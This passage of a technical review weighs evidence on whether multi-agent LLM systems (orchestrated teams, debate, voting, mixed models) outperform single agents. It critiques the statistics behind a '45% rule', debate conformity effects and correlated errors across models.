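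Fewer errors of these kinds did not lead to more solved tasks. Averaged over the first four benchmarks, orchestrated teams solved 46.3% of tasks and single agents 46.6%. Contradictory text between agents was more common in failed runs (a median of 8.1%) than in successful ones (2.3%). Contradictions may cause failures, but hard questions could equally cause both.

### The 45% rule

The study's best-known practical advice is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues derived the number from a regression, an equation fitted to all the configurations that predicts a system's success from properties of the model, the task and the team. Let P be the single agent's success and n the number of agents. Two terms of the equation involve n and P directly, and together they are

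(β₄ + β₁₇P) × log(1 + n).

Adding agents raises the predicted success when the bracket is positive and lowers it when the bracket is negative. In the preprint, β₄ was 0.063 and β₁₇ was −0.408, so the bracket is zero at P = 0.063/0.408 = 0.154. P is measured in standard deviations from its average, and Kim and colleagues convert 0.154 back to a success rate of about 45%.

The derivation does not support a threshold as precise as 45%. A positive value should put the threshold slightly above the average single agent, which solved 46.6% of tasks, so 45% is at best a round figure. The numerator, β₄, is also absent from the preprint's list of statistically significant terms, which makes the result uncertain. Finally, the calculation changes n while holding everything else constant, although a larger team also has more overhead and more duplicated work, which have their own terms.

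The final version has a bigger problem. Its 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and two models tested on PlanCraft are not independent evidence about tasks like PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a correction for this clustering. The correction raised the p-value from 0.004 to 0.105 for β₁₇, the term that makes the effect of extra agents depend on the single agent's success. The rule depends on this term. A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

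Two terms remained significant after correction. The first, the single agent's success by itself (p = 0.004), means that systems in general score higher where single agents score higher. This is unsurprising and does not show whether a team would do better than one agent. The second (p = 0.030) means that arrangements with high trace-level error amplification lose more where the single agent is strong. This is closer to Kim and colleagues' claim that the single agent's success is the most robust predictor of whether coordination helps. But the amplification figure is one constant for each arrangement, used on every benchmark, so its effect cannot be separated from that of any other trait of the same arrangement. The corrected analysis therefore supports the single agent's success as a predictor of how well systems score, and only indirectly as a predictor of the benefit from a team.

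They also report that the rule was right in 15 of 16 validation cases (94%), where each case is one model on SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. A recount from the published scores also gives 15 when the single agent is compared with the best of its four teams, but 13 when it is compared with their average.

With only 20 tasks, one task is worth five percentage points, and the confidence intervals extend about 20 points in each direction. In three of the cases where the rule correctly predicted a gain, the best team solved exactly one task more than the single agent, and the best of four noisy scores will often be one task ahead by luck. The single agent's score also determines whether a case falls below the threshold and serves as the baseline for the teams. If that score is low by chance, the case falls below the threshold and the teams look better by comparison, so some agreement with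 the rule would appear even if teams had no effect.

Still, the rule was right in 15 of 16 cases, while always expecting the best team to win would have been right in 10. The two largest gains also came where the rule predicts them. With a team, GPT-5 nano went from 5% to 35% on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 15% to 40%. WorkBench is an exception among the larger benchmarks, since single agents solved 63% of it and agents discussing it as peers solved 66%.

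Newer models give another partial check. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, Gemini 3.0 Pro 36% and 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash 34% and 48%. The model with the highest baseline again gained the least. The full equation did worse than the simple rule. It predicted that the hybrid would be the best arrangement for all three models, at 56%, but the hybrid scored 39%, 44% and 40% and was never the best.

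In the preprint, Kim and colleagues presented the equation as universal and applicable to new kinds of task. They reported an R² (the share of the variation in scores that an equation accounts for) of 0.89 on benchmarks it had not been fitted to. In the final version, the cross-validated R² fell from 0.513 to 0.373, and they acknowledge that predicting success on a new kind of task is difficult. The equation picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but these come from benchmarks it was fitted to. They now describe the threshold as "a practical selection rule", which seems about right. A team is more worth trying when a single agent usually fails than when it usually succeeds, but there is no abrupt change at 45%.

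### Equal thinking on questions without tools

Kim and colleagues gave their agents tools and an environment to explore, but Tran and Kiela used neither because they wanted to test the argument that messages can only lose information. Their questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require chaining several facts, such as finding the birthplace of the founder of the company that made a certain product. They used only the MuSiQue questions that need four steps. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and another model graded the answers against the correct ones.

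A single agent got the whole allowance of thinking tokens in one call, and five team designs split the same allowance:

- **Sequential:** a planner breaks the question into ordered steps, and each worker passes its result to the next.
- **Subtasks:** workers solve separate parts in parallel.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all read the whole question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and then criticise each other.
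- **Ensemble:** several agents answer separately, and a judge picks one answer.

In the first four designs, a final agent combines the results. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models and both question sets.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
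| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent leads mainly in the middle of the budget range. It is three points ahead of debate, the best team, at 1,000 tokens, but within a point of three teams at 10,000. The ensemble gains the most from a larger budget, improving by nearly nine points between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, presumably because each worker gets only a share of the budget, and a share of 1,000 tokens is too small for a four-step question.

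At 100 tokens, four of the five teams outperform the single agent. On FRAMES with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the sequential team scores 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%. Tran and Kiela discount results at this budget because no system produces a useful line of reasoning with it. The way tokens are counted may also favor the teams. A team makes several calls, each of which writes an answer, and any reasoning the model does in those answers does not count toward the limit.

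Tran and Kiela give too little attention to another exception. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate scored higher than the standard single agent at every budget, for example 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. A prompt that asked the single agent to list ambiguities and interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%. Tran and Kiela count systems as tied when their confidence intervals overlap, which is a lenient test for systems that answered the same questions. Debate may therefore really have been better in some of the results they call "statistically tied".

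The systems did not have to use all the tokens they were allowed. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically showed 200 to 300 tokens of thinking as a single agent and about 500 as a sequential team. These are estimates, because Google's interface does not show exactly how much thinking the model does. Any error in the comparison seems to favour the team, which used more tokens and still scored lower.

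A breakdown of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions suggests why. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, both systems were right on 265 questions and both wrong on 714. The single agent alone was right on 124, and the sequential team alone on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. Where the team alone was right, the single agent had not looked widely enough, and the correct answer appeared in its reasoning in only 12.5% of cases, compared with 41.7% for the team. Where the single agent alone was right, the team had usually drifted away from the conditions in the question. In 23 of those 124 cases, the team's reasoning contained the correct answer but its final output did not. The same happened to the single agent in 9 of the 72 cases where only the team was right.

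The single agent and the team fail on partly different questions. A perfect judge choosing between their answers would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent and 29% for the team. A real judge would do worse, and running both systems costs twice as much as running one.

Tran and Kiela also tested their prediction that a team should catch up when a single agent can't use its context well. They ran Qwen3-30B with 1,000 thinking tokens and damaged the context in different ways. When they masked 70% of the text or replaced 70% of it with random words, the sequential team overtook the single agent. At 30%, the single agent was still ahead. Deleting words hurt both and gave the team no lasting advantage. When they added on-topic but irrelevant sentences, the single agent kept a reduced lead throughout.

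This confirms the prediction, but in an unusual setting, since real documents rarely have 70% of their words scrambled. Adding irrelevant sentences on the right topic better imitates a long filing or a page of search results, and in that test the single agent remained competitive. However, the experiment didn't use contexts of hundreds of pages, where finding the relevant line might be much harder.

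Both question sets allow little benefit from expertise, because every agent in a team is the same model with a different instruction. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* describes a test better suited to specialisation. In a simulated Mars mission, a team with separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning decided what a rover should do, and a single agent given the complete scenario did the same task. With both OpenAI models tested, the single agent made somewhat better decisions and used far fewer tokens and much less time. The difference in decisions was not statistically significant after correction, so the safer conclusion is that the four specialists had no measurable advantage over the single agent.

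### Small models that match a larger one

Another argument for division is that it lets cheap models do the work of an expensive one. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the open Qwen3 models. An orchestrator with 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) directed three workers: a web searcher, a programmer who could run code, and a file reader. The workers could not talk to each other. The orchestrator read a compact shared memory of the results and goals so far instead of the full history. The main competitor was a single agent with 32 billion parameters and direct access to the same tools.

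The benchmarks were MuSiQue, GAIA (practical questions that need tools), GPQA (graduate-level science), AIME (competition mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions). The scores below, in percent, are for systems whose orchestrator or single agent reasoned at length before acting.

| System | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, 8B | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
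| Team, 8B | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| Single agent, 32B | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 6.5 |

The small team matches the large model on GAIA, beats it on AIME and is slightly behind on the other benchmarks. The AIME scores are consistent with a set of 60 problems, so the lead would be six problems. Żywot and colleagues fairly describe the small team as "competitive", but their claim that it "outperforms" the large model is true only for mathematics.

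The 8B single agent is the better comparison for judging whether division itself helps, because it has the same model and tools as the team. The team beats it by 13 points on GPQA and 15 on AIME, but by only about one point on GAIA and MuSiQue. This is odd because GAIA and MuSiQue require searching and reading, where one would expect specialised workers to help.

Tools may have hurt the single agent. It scored 50.0% on GPQA without tools and 45.5% with them, and Żywot and colleagues think that needless searches displaced knowledge the model already had. The single agent also reread its whole history on every turn and used 19,500 tokens per question on average, while the team's compact memory kept its use between 9,100 and 11,700. The team's gain may therefore come from a short, clean context, as the theory of degraded context would predict. A single agent whose software summarised its history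 might get much of the same gain, but the experiment did not test this.

Without the lengthy reasoning, the team answered in 7.9 seconds on average, while the 8B single agent took 21.8 seconds and the 32B single agent took 32.9, or 4.2 times as long as the team. The team's competitive accuracy depends on reasoning by the orchestrator, but this added only 0.6 seconds, because an orchestrator that reasoned first needed fewer turns (2.0 instead of 3.6) and fewer tool calls (1.1 instead of 2.7). When the workers reasoned at length instead, the delay grew by 6.1 seconds and accuracy barely changed. A team can therefore need more turns and messages than a single agent, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and still answer sooner if its models are small and its prompts short.

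Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator limits the team's performance and the workers hardly matter. With a reasoning 8B orchestrator, GAIA scores were 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6% for workers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on BrowseComp-Plus when they mixed strong and weak models. A weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers for models from all three companies. With Claude, for example, the scores were 42% and 37%. Differences in the workers' jobs probably explain most of the disagreement. Żywot's workers run a search or a piece of code on request, while Kim's have to investigate part of a question by themselves. The differences in Kim's test are also only two to five points on 100 tasks.

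Mixing models did not clearly improve scores in Kim and colleagues' test. Orchestrated teams that combined a strong and a weak model scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams that used only the strong model. Mixing raised the scores of teams whose models held discussions as peers by two points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

### A million steps with a vote on each

The most extreme case of division is MAKER, a system that Meyerson and colleagues presented in November 2025 in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A single agent working in one context will eventually make a mistake, and one mistake ruins the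 solution.

MAKER gave every move to fresh agents, which read only the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow. For each move, several agents made proposals independently and without discussion, and the system accepted a proposal once it was a set number of votes ahead of any other.

The effect of the voting rule is easy to calculate when there are two possible answers. Suppose each vote is right with probability 0.9 and the rule requires a lead of three. Any series of votes that ends with the right answer three ahead has a mirror image, in which every right vote is wrong and every wrong one right, and which ends with the wrong answer three ahead. The first series has three more right votes than wrong ones, so it is 9³ = 729 times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair, so the odds are 729 to 1 that the rule picks the right answer. In general,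 with a lead of k, the probability is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

| Lead required | Right on one step | Average votes per step | All of 1,000 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, no lead | 90% | 1 | practically never |
| Three | 99.86% | 3.7 | 25% |
| Five | 99.998% | 6.25 | 98% |

Raising the lead from three to five takes two thirds more votes and makes a perfect run nearly certain, where before it was unlikely. For a million steps at the same 90% accuracy per vote, a lead of eight would give a 98% chance of a perfect run, using about ten votes per step. If each vote is right 99.8% of the time, a lead of three gives a better than 99% chance. The method can handle tasks this long because the number of votes needed per step grows only slowly with the length of the task.

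Like the jury theorem, the calculation assumes independent errors. Suppose something in the position misleads the model on one move, so that it is right only 40% of the time. A lead of five then picks the right move 12% of the time, and a larger lead does so even less often. If one move in a thousand were like this, most runs would fail. The success with the puzzle is strong evidence that it contained no such moves, or that fresh samples avoided the error.

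MAKER also complicates Kim and colleagues' explanation for PlanCraft. Its puzzle is strictly sequential, since every move depends on the one before, yet dividing the work still succeeded. The handoff loses nothing, because the position of the 20 discs fits in a short message and contains everything the next agent needs. People had also designed the division of labour in advance, whereas the PlanCraft team had an orchestrator that invented unnecessary jobs. Strict order prevents agents from doing the parts at the same time, but it does not by itself rule out dividing the work.

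How far this extends beyond puzzles is uncertain. The agents did not have to find the strategy, and it was easy to tell when two votes were for the same move. Finding the cost of selling a division in a company report involves no short list of candidate answers and no rule for the next step. Meyerson and colleagues tested whether a known plan could be executed reliably. Many tiny agents with a vote did this, while one agent with a growing context could not be relied on to do so. A single program that called one model afresh for every move and counted the votes would be the same system.

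### Orchestrators trained for the job

Kim, Tran, Żywot and their colleagues instructed models to act as orchestrators or workers but did not train them for these roles. Poor delegation might therefore result from a lack of practice. For example, training could plausibly prevent the mistake made by the orchestrator that assigned a worker to check an inventory everyone could see.

Ke and colleagues (2026) built MAS-Orchestra, in which a model learns to choose the whole configuration of a team for a given task. According to Tran and Kiela's summary, the gains depend on the task's structure and on how the team verifies answers, and teams are not always better. This agrees with the results from untrained teams. A good orchestrator should learn when *not* to divide the work, and on a task like PlanCraft it may do best by behaving like a single agent.

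Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, went further with its agent swarm by training an orchestrator to create workers and run them in parallel. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Broad searches are the natural use for this, since Kim and colleagues' untrained teams gained most on them, and shorter waiting times are a benefit even if accuracy stays the same.

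Training makes a fair comparison harder because a token limit at inference doesn't count the resources used in training. If a trained team beats an untrained single agent, the cause may be the team or the training. The control would be a single agent with the same base model and a good method for summarising its own history, trained on the same tasks for as long as the team. It would then be tested with the same number of tokens as the team and, separately, with the same amount of time.

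## Experiments on debate and voting

In debate and voting, each agent answers the same question instead of taking part of the task, and the system combines their answers. This setup directly tests the claim that agents catch each other's errors. If they do, agents that read one another's answers should be right more often than agents that only vote.

In 2023, Du and colleagues found that debate improved results on six sets of tasks, from arithmetic to choosing chess moves. Six months later, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (*Should we be going MAD?*, 2023) compared several debate methods with self-consistency and other ways of combining separate lines of reasoning, and found that debate did not reliably beat them. Debate was also sensitive to its settings, and it beat every alternative in the comparison when they adjusted how readily the agents agreed with each other.

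### What discussion adds to a vote

In a debate, agents answer the same question and then discuss their answers. Choi and colleagues measured the effects of the multiple answers and the discussion separately. Five agents running the same small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The researchers took a majority vote over these first answers and another after the agents had debated. They ran the experiment with each of two models, which gives 14 pairs of model and benchmark. The table shows average accuracy in percent when every agent reads all the other agents' answers.

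| Model | One answer | Vote of five | Two rounds of debate | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 74.7 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 |

The vote happens before any agent reads another's answer, so the difference in accuracy between the vote and the debate is the effect of the discussion. Voting over five answers instead of using one raised accuracy from 67.0% to 74.7%, but two rounds of discussion then lowered it to 71.5%. Comparing the debate only with a single answer would have shown a gain of 4.5 points and made the discussion look helpful.

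The harm from debate was less consistent than the averages suggest. Much of the loss came from arithmetic, where Qwen scored 99% with a vote and 76% after two rounds of debate. Without arithmetic, debate was only about one point behind the vote. It beat the vote on six of the 14 pairs and tied on one. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on school mathematics and debate scored 94.0%.

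Choi and colleagues also tried to improve the debate. In one version, an agent that had given the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average to 83% after five rounds, well above the vote, but no real system could do it because it requires knowing the answers. They also tested two practical versions, one in which agents kept an answer that matched the majority and one in which they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both reached about 76% after two rounds, which is better than ordinary debate but slightly below the vote taken before the debate.

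### An audit of nine studies

In the *PACE* audit from November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for the same pattern in 516 multi-agent configurations from nine other published studies, including orchestrated teams as well as debates. The multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines that drew several independent answers or had a matched budget, and they tied or trailed them in 74% of the comparisons.

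Five of the studies compared the same multi-agent systems with both a single answer and a vote or similar combination of several answers. The multi-agent systems beat the single answer 123 times, but 53 of those wins disappeared against the combined answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that only 15 of those 53 wins over the single answer were large enough to distinguish from chance.

The audit is a preprint by a single author, who chose the studies by hand, and six of the nine were intended as sceptical checks of multi-agent systems. One study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations, and without it the average deficit shrinks to 2.9 points. The set also includes the experiments of Kim and colleagues and of Tran and Kiela, so it is not independent of the evidence in the previous section. Those two are the only studies with a matched budget, and their average deficit is 1.2 points. Sajjadi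 Mohammadabadi accordingly says that the averages describe this collection and not the whole literature. Still, eight of the nine study means are negative. The one positive mean, of 2.0 points, rests on two configurations read from published plots of accuracy against cost, without a match for each question.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment with Llama 3.1-8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds and scored 56.7%. A vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used 29% fewer tokens. The difference in scores could be due to chance, but the confidence interval rules out an advantage for debate of more than about 3.5 percentage points. A vote over the debaters' own first answers would have scored within one percentage point of the debate and used 78% fewer tokens.

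Another test replaced every message in the debate with an answer to a different question, cut or repeated to match the original message's length. Accuracy was 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than with relevant messages. With 250 questions, that difference is too small to mean much.

The methods differed more in how often they produced unanimous wrong answers. After debating, all five agents gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A user who trusts unanimous answers would therefore be misled far more often by debate, even though the two methods are about equally accurate.

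### Newer tests with more models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. It compares a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model, so both methods generate nine answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
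|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on every task except arithmetic, where there was little room to improve. It did about as well as voting on three tasks and worse on common sense. Agents wrote about the same number of tokens under both methods, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting because its agents had to read each other's answers. It also took 1.6 times as long.

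Across the experiment, debate changed 7.6% of answers from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% when the agents read each other's answers once, then stayed flat through five rounds. With these models, collecting more independent answers corrects about as many errors as debate and uses fewer tokens.

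Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that had made debate look worse than it was. Some of their models write tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per turn, and the growing transcript filled the context until the agents had no room left to answer. Those empty answers counted as wrong. In the first runs, debate scored 1.8 points below the vote. When the researchers repeated the affected runs with a longer context, the gap shrank to less than 0.1 points, and one model's score on a set of science questions rose from 24% to 82%. The same fault could explain some of the losses that other studies report for long debates.

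Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found a small gain from debate. They ran three agents on each of three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters. Three rounds of debate beat a vote over the agents' first answers by 1.2 points with two of the models, and by an inconclusive 0.5 with the third. They describe the vote and the debate as using equal computation, but the vote uses only the three first answers, while the debate adds nine more. Their reflection condition is a better control, because the same agents reconsider the question for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. Debate clearly beat reflection with only one model, mainly because reflection lowered that model's accuracy.

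Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after reflection, depending on the model. This can happen without any change in the accuracy of the majority vote. Suppose at least two of three agents give the same wrong answer on 30 of 100 questions, and all three agree on 10 of those 30. If debate persuades the lone dissenter on 15 of the other 20, the majority is still wrong on 30 questions, but all three agents now agree on 25 of them. The user then loses a useful warning, since a split vote is a sign that a question may be hard.

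### How agents come to share a wrong answer

In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) reproduce a debate among three agents about what a person having fun feels. Two agents chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading each other's answers, all three switched, so the majority answer became "laughter" even though no agent had introduced a new fact.

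More often, the minority joins the majority. When Batra and colleagues' agents started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. This helps when the majority is right. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) tested agents on logic puzzles. Agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, while the accuracy of agents facing a wrong majority varied widely by model. Groups rarely overturned a wrong majority, but the cases in which they did contributed most to the final accuracy. Such reversals were more common in Ferreira and colleagues' debates, where teams of identical models overturned 43% of wrong first-round majorities and mixed teams overturned 64%.

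Models also change their answers when asked to reconsider alone, so not every switch is conformity. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares what agents did after seeing only their peers' answers, without any reasoning, with what they did after reconsidering in isolation. Of 2,436 changes made after seeing peers' answers, 55% were by agents that also changed their answer in isolation, and 39% were by agents that kept their answer in isolation but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. Of the answers that agents kept in isolation, about 29% changed to a peer's answer.

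Batra and colleagues tested when agents decide on an answer. They made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, this immediate answer matched the agent's eventual new answer in 65% of the cases where it changed its mind, compared with 22% in the reflection condition. The gap was similar with Gemma and smaller with Llama. In many cases, the reasoning an agent writes in a debate justifies a decision it has already made, so the arguments in a transcript are weak evidence that the agent weighed them.

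With Qwen, a peer's reasoning without its final answer moved the agent reading it about twice as far as the answer alone did. This contradicts the assumption in Choi and colleagues' model that agents only count answers. It does not show that sound reasoning persuades agents more than unsound reasoning, which would have to be true for debate to raise accuracy.

Agents also defer to peers that the prompt describes as reliable. Batra and colleagues labelled the author of a message as a professor or a member of the public, with a strong or poor record on similar questions. The stated record influenced all three models more than the title did, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. Trusting a good record may be sensible, but the agents cannot check whether the label is true. In many role-based systems, the designer calls one agent the expert, which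 gives that agent's errors more influence along with its correct answers.

An agent with the right answer may abandon it when other agents disagree. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that judge answers, reports that when three copies of one model initially disagreed, wrong arguments from its peers swayed the correct agent in 35% to 40% of cases. The protocol told each agent to criticise the others' reasoning, and this step made the correct agent less certain of its verdict. Telling agents that they will receive a payoff only for correct answers doesn't seem to help. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents given this instruction abandoned right answers about as often as they did without it, and in many cases more often.

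Over many rounds, these effects remove almost all of the agents' independence. Batra and colleagues extended some debates to twelve rounds. On questions where the agents had first disagreed, 94% to 99% of the groups ended up unanimous, compared with about 36% when agents reflected alone. By the formula from survey statistics, the three debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, and three agents that reflected alone were equivalent to 1.7 to 2.1.

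### Errors that different models share

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On the first, with 71 models and four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

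Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A team of leading models from different companies may therefore be less diverse than it appears.

Two later studies show that shared errors weaken a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have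 produced fewer than one such case.

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that the share of questions that every model gets wrong matters more than the correlation between pairs of models. If a system's final answer is always one of its members' answers, its accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus this share. The limit applies to any vote, but not to a debate that reaches an answer none of its agents started with, as some of Du and colleagues' debates did.

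Pairwise correlations between models' errors do not determine how often all the models are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of the first two are independent. If the third model's errors are independent of both, all three are wrong together on 12.5% of questions. If the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, this rises to 25%. If the third is wrong exactly when only one of the first two is wrong, it falls to zero. In all three cases, the correlation between any two models' errors is zero.

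Chen measured the share of questions that every model got wrong, using 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. On multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, the models practically never all failed on the same question, partly because with so many models one is likely to guess right. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. Tasks such as the company report have no options either, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often a whole team would miss something.

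Some of these shared failures may come from flaws in the tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers, and it lists faulty questions as a possible cause, alongside similar training data and common misconceptions. Its sample had only 46 questions. Chen's automatic grading can also mark a right answer wrong when it fails to extract the answer from a long response, and the highest figures are based on 10 and 17 questions. The exact percentages are uncertain, but studies with different models, subjects and grading methods all find far more shared errors than would be expected if models erred independently.

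### Mixing different models

Most of the debates above used several copies of one model. Defenders of debate argue that a fair test should mix models, because people benefit from discussion by knowing different things. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, after finding little benefit from the usual kind of debate. They tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. Each method beat a single agent told to reason step by step in no more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

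They then made one change, having the system choose at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-70B each time an agent wrote an answer. The table compares the average accuracy (in percent, over the nine benchmarks) of these mixed debates with that of debates that used only one of the models.

| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' method | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 |
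| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that mixing models improved every method, by up to 8.2%. But they compare each mixed debate with the average of the two single-model debates, and someone who has both models could use the better one. Compared with the better single-model debate, mixing gained a little over two points with the first two methods, made almost no difference with the third and lost 1.7 points with the fourth.

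Mixing models improved debate, but only enough to bring it about level with simpler uses of the better model, GPT-4o-mini. Based on the paper's listed scores, GPT-4o-mini reasoning alone step by step averaged 77.0%, slightly more than the best mixed debate. On the seven benchmarks where a vote was possible, a vote over several GPT-4o-mini answers averaged 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for the best mixed debate.

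Ferreira and colleagues compared debates among different models with votes among those same models, using 80 teams of three. The debates scored 88.4% on average, and votes over nine answers scored 89.4%. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it appeared again with a second set of questions. Teams of five agents drawn from four different models showed no clear difference between the two methods. Mixing models often helped. In 19 cases, a team of weak or middling models scored at least ten points above its best member after debating. In these cases, debate gained 13.5 points on average and voting gained 16.4.

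Other tests show that a weak member can hold a team back. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed teams of small models usually scored between the worst and best single-model teams. In *SLMJury*, the best mixed debate scored 84.5%, while its strongest member scored 87.8% alone.

A similar dispute concerns mixture-of-agents, a design in which several models write answers and another model combines them, sometimes over several layers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reports that a combination of open models beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model judges replies to users' requests. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tested a variant called Self-MoA, which keeps the combining step but draws all the answers from the strongest model. Self-MoA did better than mixing models on many benchmarks, particularly when the mixed models differed in quality.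 Answers from a more diverse set of models improve the combined answer only if the added answers are good enough.

Chen extends this result to frontier models. From a pool of 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chen formed all 455 possible teams of three and compared each team's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote scored 10 points lower on a hard benchmark and 2 points lower on an easier mix, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

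The result changed when the models were about equally good. Chen picked six with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared answers from three different models with three answers from the best one. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 across the different models and 0.80 across the best model's repeated answers. The mixed team scored 2.7 points higher on average and won in all 60 data splits Chen tried. On mathematics, its advantage was 2.0 points and no longer significant. This is the best evidence that mixing strong models can help, but Chen only combined the models' answers and did not have them debate. None of these studies tested whether discussion among equally good frontier models would improve on their vote.

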